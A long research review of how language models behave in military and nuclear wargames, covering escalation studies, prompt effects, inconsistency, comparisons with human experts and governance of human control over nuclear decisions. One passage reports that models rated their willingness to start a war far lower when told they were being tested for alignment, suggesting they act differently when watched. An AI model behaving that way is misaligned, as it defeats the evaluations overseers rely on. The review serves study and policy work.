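GPT-4-Base escalated most in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that it was the only one of the five models without RLHF, a later stage of training. This fits the idea that training text pushes models towards escalation and RLHF restrains them. But models without RLHF also follow instructions badly, so some of GPT-4-Base's moves may have been confusion rather than aggression.

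Under Payne's hypothesis, pressure should also affect the most restrained model most. GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78 on his escalation ladder in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one. Claude's average rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. If the deadline had affected play only through the game's rules, all three models should have responded. Even when GPT-5.2 escalated, it never chose strategic nuclear war itself.

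These results are consistent with a threshold, but they don't show that RLHF created it. Claude and Gemini were already escalating without deadlines, so there was less room for deadlines to change their behavior. Payne also accepts that outsiders can't see how OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, and that it may have started from a different base model. Anthropic and Google also train their models on human preferences, so the hypothesis requires OpenAI's training to have produced more restraint than theirs, which nobody outside the companies can check.

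### Fifty words of instruction

Users can change a model's instructions but not its training. Elbaum and Panter repeated the peaceful starting scenario from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* with Mistral-7B, a small open model, playing all eight nations for 14 simulated days. They chose this model partly because its developer had done little to make it safe, which should make it harder to restrain.

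They tried two kinds of change. One lowered the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. The other added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. They ran ten games with each change.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
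| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The model's training was the same in every row, so training alone didn't determine how much it escalated. The research summary helped much less than asking the model to think about de-escalation. This suggests that the model had already learned relevant ideas but didn't use them unprompted, rather than that it had read too little about avoiding escalation. The evidence is weak, because a 50-word summary is a poor substitute for a large body of writing.

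The effect of temperature suggests that chance plays a part. Perhaps a model occasionally makes an unlikely aggressive move, and the other seven nations respond to it. Such moves would be rarer at a low temperature.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but ten games per setting with one small model can't support such a broad conclusion. Nuclear actions did fall to zero with the de-escalation instruction, but there had been only about six across the ten original games. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that always recommended doing nothing would get an excellent score, even though it could be a terrible adviser to a country under attack.

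Instructions can also make models more escalatory. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, were newer than those in most of the nuclear studies. The escalatory actions included economic pressure and withdrawal from the alliance but not nuclear strikes, so the study is evidence about how easily prompts influence models rather than about nuclear use.

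### Answers that change by chance

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such prompts accounted for 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, so its high rate reflects instability more than a settled preference. But a more consistent model isn't necessarily more restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often.

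Free answers don't solve this problem. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models, all now out of date, to advise the US president in a crisis with China over Taiwan. They collected 20 written answers to the same prompt and used software to score the similarity in meaning of each of the 190 possible pairs:

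inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

A score of 0 means two texts are identical, and a score near 1 means they are unrelated. To calibrate the measure, the researchers altered ordinary texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, while changing the meaning gave 0.37. They therefore treated 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference, and all five models scored above that. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first answer was to hold talks through the United Nations and withdraw a damaged destroyer for repairs. The second was to set up a hotline, spend $200 million to speed up automated ship defences, and allow the use of flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats.

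Both of those answers are fairly cautious, and the score measures how much answers differ, not how aggressive they are, so the results don't show that models swing between peace and war. Shrivastava and colleagues did show that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change the advice, even at a temperature of zero. League and Dawson's trials also used free moves, so results from only a few runs could easily be misleading.

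Some evidence also suggests that a fixed list of options does not distort answers much. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with the extra option "None of the above". The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects, and then wrote their own proposals. Most of these combined listed options or attached conditions to them. In 28 of the 40 cases, at least one of two reviewers matched the proposal to the option that the model had usually chosen before. Of the other 12, eight leaned towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. A fixed list may therefore make models look slightly harsher, at least when they answer single questions.

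### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would test their explanation properly. Researchers would take one scenario and one fixed version of one model, so that a company's update couldn't change the results halfway through. They would then vary whether players write their own moves or choose from a list, and whether players set their own goals or receive one. This gives four combinations, and each possible cause should leave a different pattern of nuclear use:

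| Main cause | Free moves, own goal | Free moves, assigned goal | Listed moves, own goal | Listed moves, assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assigned goal | Low | High | Low | High |
| The list of moves | Low | Low | High | High |
| Goal and list together | Low | Low | Low | High |
| The model itself | High | High | High | High |

League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. For example, if researchers ran each combination 100 times and saw nuclear use in 10% of games under one condition and 30% under another, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 11 points. With five runs of each, they would expect nuclear use in one game or none under the first condition and in one or two under the second, which is too few to tell whether the conditions differ.

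If researchers assign models only a goal like "resolve the dispute on your terms", they can't tell whether the models escalate because they have a goal or because this goal requires a victory. They could add a condition in which the goal is to end the crisis without nuclear use. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that changing the goal in this way could make a large difference to escalation.

The experiment could show whether escalation comes from the game or the model, but not whether it comes from the training text or the later training, because a single fixed model has already gone through both. To separate those two, researchers could use an open model whose developer has released versions from before and after the later training. Both versions would have learned from the same text, so differences between them in the same game would come mainly from the later training. Researchers could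 also test the text itself, at greater expense, by training copies of one model on additional writing about de-escalation, which Panda and Reddie want strategists to produce more of, and seeing whether the copies behave differently.

League and Dawson write that if the game causes the escalation, then earlier studies measured the test setup and not the models. That would be only partly reassuring, because real crises also have opponents, deadlines and leaders who want to win. A staff officer who asked a model how to defeat an enemy before the end of the week would create much the same conditions as the games in which models escalated most.

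## Can AI players replace people in wargames?

A traditional wargame takes 12 to 18 months to produce, according to the briefing slides for the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, a new wargaming system. Language models can play through a crisis in minutes. If they made decisions the way people do, researchers could run a game hundreds of times, which they have never been able to do with senior officials.

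### The "category error"

Panda and Reddie argue that this hope is a "category error" because it treats a wargame as a search for the best move instead of a way to study human judgement. On their account, a game reveals players' professional habits, tolerance for risk and beliefs that they might never mention in an interview. When models play each other, the data describe the models. Since people would still control any nuclear war that is likely today, Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models reveal little about such a war.

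The argument also needs the premise that models are a poor substitute for people. Data about one thing can be evidence about another, as when medical researchers learn about human diseases from mice, provided they know where mice and humans differ. Language models learn from human writing, so it isn't absurd to hope that they reproduce human choices. Panda and Reddie give good reasons for doubt, including the shortage of writing about de-escalation and the difficulty of explaining why a model made a particular move. But these are reasons to expect differences between models and people, and researchers can measure those differences, so "category error" seems too strong.

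League and Dawson agree that games played only by models are mainly informative about models, and that AI can help people design and run games. But they object that future decision-makers may be teams of people and AI, so they would define wargaming as the study of "decision-maker cognition", human or not. They offer the analogy of a game about the starship *Enterprise* in *Star Trek*, which would fail if it modelled the captain but left out the rest of the bridge crew, including the android Data.

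This is a good argument for studying human-AI teams, but a weaker one for games with no people in them. If a president will read options that a model helped to write, the obvious experiment is to have a model advise people and let them decide whether to follow its advice. Such games could also identify where AI influence makes human choices more dangerous. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, considers this as important as improving those choices. League and Dawson add that a government could better predict a rival's decisions if it knew what the rival's models tend to recommend. That would help only if the rival usually follows the advice, which games between models can't show.

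The remaining disagreement is fairly small. Panda and Reddie object to treating models' behavior as evidence about people, but not to studying that behavior.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

The most direct comparison comes from Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. (The abstract of the conference version by Lamparth and colleagues gives 107, apparently the first half of the sample.)

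Each team advised the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, teams set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the researchers varied whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo. Teams had 21 possible actions across the two moves, including diplomacy, conventional strikes and invasion, but no nuclear options.

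GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. In each game, one model wrote a discussion among six imaginary players and then gave the team's choices. The researchers ran 80 games for each setup.

The models did well at showing which changes to the scenario mattered. Like the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded to China's stance but not to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-3.5 differed only in also responding to training. A researcher who used only GPT-4 would have reached the same conclusions about all three factors as one who used the experts, and this is the best evidence so far in favour of AI players.

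The match was less close for individual actions and for how the first move related to the second:

| Players | Actions (of 21) with no significant difference from experts | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after a de-escalatory move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

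Counting matching actions is a lenient test of the models. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a model could differ from the experts by about 18 percentage points on an action that half the teams chose without the difference being statistically significant. The count also gives increasing arms production the same weight as firing on Chinese boats. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, yet it was more likely than the other two models to open fire.

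The results of this experiment are more mixed than Payne's description of the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to choose "hold fire unless fired upon", but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on the Chinese boats more often. Those priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

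A more serious problem is that the models failed to represent differences between people. Lamparth and colleagues described every player on some teams as a "strict pacifist" and every player on others as an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in what the teams did. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony". Such a game would probably never produce a revolt against the head of state like the one in Schneider and colleagues' cyber game.

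League and Dawson consider control the main advantage of AI players, because a designer can write each player's background into the prompt. But these descriptions had little effect on these three models. Newer models may play a role better, and using a separate model for each player might produce real arguments, but both possibilities need testing. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that a model would capture how weird people are, even if it could mirror human decisions in a wargame.

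### Nuclear options and mixed teams

No published experiment appears to have put human experts and current models through the same nuclear crisis, so it is unknown whether the models in Payne's tournament were more aggressive than people would have been. The SIGNAL games had human players, but their rules were too different for a comparison. Researchers could run Payne's game with people. They could also have models play the cyber game, which 115 human teams have already played. That would be inexpensive, but the results are public and might be in a model's training data.

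*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models in tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. The more than 200 people who took part outperformed the models. They also seem to have treated the models much like human opponents, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a model to play the enemy in a wargame. However, Blotto players don't have to interpret threats or persuade a cabinet.

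*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) has a design that nuclear researchers could borrow. Forty people from a university played 82 games of conquest and negotiation, with one person against three models in each game. The researchers then ran games from the same 82 starting positions with only models playing. Comparing the two sets of games shows what changes when a model replaces a person.

There is even less research on teams in which people and models decide together. The U.S. Air Force tested such teams in its DASH 2 exercise, where the software made recommendations in under ten seconds. But the task was managing a battle, which is very different from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The choice of human players could also affect the results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that people at the U.S. Military Academy are less prone to automation bias than the general public. A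 game that teams online volunteers with models might therefore exaggerate how readily officers would defer to a machine.

### A thousand runs of one model

More runs can't correct a bias that is present in every run. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher weighing a steak with a thumb on the scale. Weighing it a hundred times gives a very precise result that is still too high.

Suppose that people would use nuclear weapons in 20% of the runs of some game, while a model does so in 50%. The model's bias is 30 points. If researchers use *n* runs of the model to estimate the human rate, the typical size of their error is

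typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the model's own rate. With 10 runs, the typical error is about 34 points. With 1,000 runs, it is still about 30. The margin of error that the researchers would report shrinks from 31 points to 3, so the answer looks ten times more precise but is hardly any closer to the truth.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, gives an example of how large such a bias could be. He asked 20 recent models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. The average over 6,400 answers was 20.7. When he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average over another 6,400 answers fell to 7.3. If the answers are treated as independent, each average has a margin of error of half a point or less, far smaller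 than the difference between them. All 20 models gave lower ratings on average with the added sentence. The chance of success was the most important factor in 17 models' answers without the sentence, but in only eight models' answers with it.

A model may recognise a wargame as a test and could then behave differently from how it would when advising a real staff, although Chupilkin's sentence was an unusually direct hint. Using several models can reveal some biases, but models trained on similar text may have the same ones.

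Detecting a shared bias requires *calibration*, which means comparing the models with some standard outside them. League and Dawson suggest three.

One way to assess an AI player is to compare its play with the best possible strategy. For a simple enough game, researchers can calculate that strategy, or train another program to find it, and see how far a language model falls short. This measures how well the model plays, but not whether it plays like a person. It also requires knowing how much the players value each outcome, and nobody can say what a government would give up to keep an ally or avoid humiliation.

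AI players can also be judged against historical crises, but their training data includes accounts of those crises. A model that "predicts" a Soviet withdrawal from Cuba in 1962 may just be repeating what happened. League and Dawson propose starting with an accurate historical scenario and changing it a little at a time to find when the model stops repeating the record. Crises that occurred after a model was trained would avoid this problem, but there are few of them, and no historical case covers a nuclear exchange between two states.

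The third standard is how people play the same game, as in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. It is the most useful standard if the goal is to replace human players. But a model that matched human play perfectly would also reproduce people's bias towards action in wargames and the effects of knowing that nobody will die, so it could make the games cheaper but not more realistic.

### Supporting roles

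AI can do much of the supporting work in a wargame without replacing the human players. Panda and Reddie recommend language models for writing scenarios and updates between moves, preparing answers to questions players might ask, helping a human team think through an enemy's reactions, and searching hundreds of pages of notes for places where players' stated reasons don't match their decisions. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an essay by a wargaming practitioner, describes many of these uses as fairly normal now, though most were still being demonstrated about a year earlier. The essay also suggests using models to run a scenario thousands of times before the human players arrive, to see the range of possible outcomes.

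These tasks have different risks. An analyst can check a model's summary of a debate against the transcript, but it is harder to notice how a model's scenario has influenced the players. A model that writes long, vivid briefings could add a dozen stray details like the port that many teams in the cyber game fixed on. Using a model to play the enemy also brings back the calibration problem, because the human team will react to the model's mistakes. Human stand-ins, such as the Americans who played the Soviets in Proud Prophet, have a similar weakness.

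Adjudication is the supporting role with the best measurements. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026), who works on an exercise series called the Long Game Project, examined 378 player actions from nine games about a cyber incident. Players stated their odds of success, an adjudicator turned those odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die roll decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and had Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judge the same actions twice. When a model could only adjust a target from the rulebook, its second set of rulings changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes. When it set the target freely, the second set changed 14% to 16%, or 53 to 60 of the 378 actions.

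Epstein notes that some difference was inevitable because a rulebook keeps rulings consistent. Switching from one model to the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than running the same model again, so how much freedom designers give an AI umpire probably matters more than which model they use. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes but changed the number of successful actions by only eight, which shows that totals can hide changes in individual outcomes. Epstein measured how stable the rulings were and did not assess whether they were right.

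### Hundreds of runs on American nuclear strategy

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence research institute RUSI, describes how Leo Keay uses AI models to explore possible nuclear wars. This approach lies somewhere between supporting human games and replacing them. His scenarios include a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and a war involving the United States, China and Russia in 2035. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. He repeats the process hundreds of times under varying conditions.

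In these runs, a side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, rather than when the state was about to collapse. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the runs most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining amid severe damage. Keay says the aim is exploration, "not prediction".

That aim partly avoids Panda and Reddie's objection. If a model finds a route to nuclear war that nobody had considered, people can judge whether it is plausible, whatever produced it. But "most common" and "usually" describe frequencies in the runs, which depend on the model and the material Keay gave it. They can't show planners how likely a limited nuclear war is to stay limited, and misjudging that would be dangerous.

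Keay reports that tabletop exercises with people and his own political-military analysis led to similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most plausible. This is a useful check, and more than most model-played games have had. It would be stronger if the comparison were independent, but the model had already read lessons from wargames, and the essay doesn't say whether they came from the same exercises.

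### Military programmes

American military organisations are already building AI into their wargames, mostly alongside human players. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the Pentagon, announced its GenWar Lab in October 2025. Language models there play advisers and enemy leaders in tabletop exercises, and other software translates players' plain-English orders into commands for a physics-based combat simulation. The team hopes to run potentially hundreds of games in days (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). NextGen Defense reports that developers are adapting the lab's tools for classified networks and sensitive data about adversaries.

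Kevin Mather, who heads the lab, said of its AI players in Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025), "We won't remotely claim that they're making optimal decisions." He added that AI can offer "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster. In the same article, Benjamin Jensen, who later led the nuclear decision-making benchmark, warned that analysis could be reduced to "Here is what an LLM said". He thought developers had not tested most commonly used models enough on strategy.

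The Air Force first used WarMatrix in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part and played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*. The system includes a language model for research, planning and analysis, but a physics-based simulation calculates the results of combat. This suits questions like whether a missile reaches a ship, but physics can't determine whether Beijing would interpret the strike as the start of a nuclear attack. C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026) reports that the Air Force has also sought simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time (about nine seconds per simulated day).

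According to the Air Force's briefing, WarMatrix cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%. If that applied to the whole 12 to 18 months, a game would take roughly two and a half to five and a half months. The figure comes from the programme itself, and the slides don't explain how it was measured. It also covers only speed, and none of these programmes has published evidence that its AI players decide as people would, or that officers who train with them make better decisions.

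The Marine Corps' "Mindgame" tournament, due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, may provide some evidence about AI opponents in conventional combat. It will match service members and other defence personnel against an AI adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the adversary uses computational game theory, and that the language model is in a separate tool that helps players review their decisions afterwards.

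## What would keep human control of nuclear decisions effective?

Wargames have so far shown little about whether a leader would notice bad advice from a machine and reject it. Governments have relied instead on a promise that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Versions of this promise differ in how much control they leave to people.

### What governments have promised

France, Britain and the United States made the broadest promise in 2022, when they committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The promise appeared in their paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises the three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear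 Nexus*, a SIPRI report, that Pakistan later endorsed similar wording. That wording was in the non-binding "Blueprint for Action" from a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. According to Saltini, China took part in the summit but did not sign the blueprint.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, China agreed to a narrower statement, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement doesn't cover the information used to make that decision, and it appears in official accounts of their meeting, not in a treaty.

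| State | Source of the promise | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 paper, Seoul blueprint, statement with China | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision |
| Britain, France | 2022 paper, Seoul blueprint | The same |
| Pakistan | Seoul blueprint only | The same |
| China | Statement with the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia, India, Israel, North Korea | No clear official position | – |

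Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have accepted some version of a commitment to human control of nuclear decisions, although Pakistan has done so only by endorsing a summit document. The closest Russia has come is a December 2024 interview in which the general who commands its land-based nuclear missiles said that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", because the technology still needed study. His view could change as the technology improves.

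American law covers less than the American promise of human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* quotes section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which protects the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This covers carrying out the president's order but not informing the president beforehand. The section is also a statement of policy, which guides the Pentagon without prohibiting any particular system. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2023 that would have gone further by barring the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it too covered only the launch.

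### A resolution that nuclear-armed states opposed

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico and adopted on 1 December, "demands" human control and oversight of NC3 systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell other states voluntarily how they are doing this, as far as their security allows. Such resolutions are not legally binding.

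The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The committee vote a month earlier was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons, and three had already promised much of what the resolution demands. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour.

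The American objection quoted in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) was to a different resolution, on military AI in general. The US delegation said that resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The same worry probably contributed to the American vote on the nuclear resolution, but the text's wording suggests other reasons too. It calls for human control over whole systems, while the 2022 promise covers only critical actions. Read strictly, it could include software that picks the safest route for a message. The resolution also begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of nuclear deterrence.

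Some non-nuclear states also object to the promise because they fear that a rule about how people decide to use nuclear weapons will make using them seem legitimate. The United States included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in its 2023 declaration on military AI, but reportedly removed it later that year to win the support of such states. By September 2024 the declaration, without that sentence, had 55 supporters. The Assembly's phrase "pending the total elimination" seems to address this objection, but it may also have lost votes among the countries whose behaviour Mexico wanted to change.

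The NPT has so far contributed little. Saltini wrote in early 2025 that AI had not been on the treaty's agenda. Experts from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states discussed the subject at an online meeting in June 2024, and groups of non-nuclear states submitted papers on flawed design, biased data and faster escalation before the 2026 review conference. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) suggests that neither the conference nor the five states had settled the matter by September 2026. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, found no agreed definitions or means of holding anyone accountable, and no sustained talks on putting the principle of human control into practice.

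The Assembly's resolution put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### What the promises leave open

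A president could keep the promise to China by making the decision personally, even if software had detected the attack, judged the enemy's intentions and drafted every option. The 2022 wording is better because it includes "informing", but no government has fully spelled out which actions are critical to informing a decision. This is already a practical question. In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was talking about analysing and interpreting data, which presumably informs decisions.

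American policy also sets a lower standard for conventional weapons, requiring only "appropriate levels of human judgment", but conventional intelligence can still start a nuclear crisis. People handled the false report about the Chinese ship at every stage, so a rule requiring a person at each step would not have stopped it. An effective rule would also need to specify what that person must be able to do.

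Diplomats have worked on a similar question for autonomous conventional weapons since 2014. Su and colleagues cite a UN summary of states' views from 2024. On this account, people need enough information about the weapon and the situation, the ability to exercise judgement and to limit the machine's tasks, and the ability to interrupt it or switch it off. Adapting this list to nuclear decisions, and adding what experiments have found about people who work with AI, gives five conditions that someone could test:

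| Condition | A possible test | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Measure how long staff have between the software's verdict and their own | They can't consult another source before they must answer |
| Independent information | Remove the AI's output and repeat the assessment | Staff can't reach any conclusion without it |
| Known error rates | Test the version in use under realistic conditions | Only the developer's general test scores exist |
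| A real power to refuse | Plant errors in exercises and count how many staff reject | Staff approve nearly all of them |
| A record for review | Ask outsiders to reconstruct a past decision | They can't tell what the AI contributed |

Time may be the hardest of these to provide. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance. One strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan had reasons to stress the danger, but even a few minutes would have left little time for checking.

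The main cause was the short distance and the missile's speed, not AI. A government in that position will still be tempted to let software make the assessment, and an officer with 30 seconds can do little except agree. Giving up plans for prompt retaliation, as Kimball suggests, would help more than better software, at least for states whose forces can survive an attack. That would be much harder for a government that doubts its forces would survive, as Pakistan's might.

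Independent information takes time to collect, so the conditions can conflict. On Blair's timeline of a missile attack, the president has roughly seven minutes to think. A two-minute check by a second team would use more than a quarter of that. The check might still be worthwhile, because learning that the second team sees no missiles would probably help a president more than two extra minutes of thought. The conditions conflict much less in a slower crisis. A staff could routinely have one group work without AI and compare its results with those of the group using AI. It could also mark every AI-written passage, and keep the mark when someone copies the passage into another report.

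Error rates are harder to establish than they sound. Suppose a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests. The highest error rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 tests without an error, the true error rate could still be 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests without an error. A computer can run that many, but nearly all would be simulations, so the result would apply to real attacks only if the simulations resembled them. An update to the model would also put the result in doubt. For a language model that summarises intelligence, testers would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

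Testing is still useful. A program that fails 30 of 300 tests is clearly unfit for warning, and its users should know that. But a claim that testers found no errors means little without the number of tests.

Staff can have the formal power to reject software's assessments and never use it. Suppose that two officers each review 1,000 assessments, 50 of which are wrong. One officer approves all of them. The other rejects 40 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10 of the correct ones. The second officer has stopped 80% of the errors, but their approval rates are similar, at 100% and 95%. A commander can tell the two apart only by knowing which assessments are wrong, which in practice means planting errors in exercises. These exercises need equipment separate from the live system. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live computers, which falsely showed a huge Soviet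 attack.

Nobody in the American system can overrule the president's order, so the ability to overrule software matters mainly for the assessments and options prepared before the president decides. That ability also depends on what happens to people who use it. An officer who expects a reprimand for wrongly overruling the software, but none for wrongly agreeing with it, has good reason to agree.

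A record should include the model's version, the question, the full answer and what each person did with it. The full answer needs to be saved because a language model can answer the same question differently the next day. There would probably be no inquiry after a nuclear war, so records would be useful for reviewing exercises and near misses. In the case of the Chinese ship, a record could show how officials found the error. Official bodies in two nuclear-armed states have asked for something similar for other military uses of AI. Pakistan has proposed national mechanisms to investigate failures of autonomous weapons, and the French armed forces ministry's ethics committee wants clear chains of responsibility whatever the AI does.

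Even if a government met all five conditions, its leader could still choose nuclear war for bad reasons, because the conditions protect people's judgement from only some kinds of error.

### Reviews, tests and thresholds

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out *fail-safe reviews*, regular, independent examinations of how accidents, mistakes or unauthorised acts could lead to nuclear use. Su and colleagues cite a US review from 2022. In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new generation of reviews that cover AI, including its spread into intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. This breadth is the proposal's main strength, because a review limited to NC3 would miss a chatbot used in an ordinary intelligence office.

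NTI itself notes that earlier reviewers could assume a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately, and that neither assumption is safe with AI. A periodic review also describes a system on one date, while the software may change every few months. Governments will probably keep the findings secret, so a review could make a country's weapons safer without reassuring its rivals. These limits are not a reason to skip reviews.

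The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more technical measure, a standard risk-assessment framework for AI in NC3 and in the upkeep of warheads. Testers would measure how often a model confabulates on the kind of data it would handle in use. They would also watch tired, distracted or pressured operators use the model, and have specialists attack it as an enemy would. This comes close to testing two of the conditions above, known error rates and a real power to refuse. Five defence and nuclear bodies would write the framework, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it.

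The weak point of these tests is who would run them. STRATCOM has told the Senate that it will use AI, and the AI office's job includes spreading the technology, so both would be judging tools they want. Outsiders would be more neutral, but they know less about nuclear operations and could find it harder to make the tests realistic enough to be useful. Kimball's proposal for independent audits could help if the auditors had access to classified systems.

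In a brief for the European Leadership Network, a London research group, Saltini suggests thresholds that would rule out some uses of AI, on the principle that an AI failure must never lead to catastrophe. Whether a use passes depends on the model's technical weaknesses, its role in or near NC3, and the human control and backups around it. An image-recognition program that feeds early warning would fail if it had no backup, but might pass if it were one of several sources.

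This is a sensible way to sort the uses, but "never" is a demanding standard. Almost any program that helps to detect missiles could contribute to a catastrophe through a chain of further failures, so a strict reading would ban most AI in warning systems, including software that catches faulty sensors. A looser reading would require governments to set an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and the data can't establish very small probabilities. The thresholds would be easiest to apply in extreme cases, allowing training software and excluding a program that can order a launch.

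### Limits on automated action

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. This is fairly simple for a launch order, because the system could refuse any order without human authentication. It is much harder for conventional actions. To block a strike on a command post that also controls nuclear forces, the firebreak would have to recognise what the post does and how the enemy would see the attack, which people already find difficult to judge. Military planners will also object that a malfunctioning firebreak could stop a lawful order. This reflects an old conflict between making sure nuclear weapons always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise.

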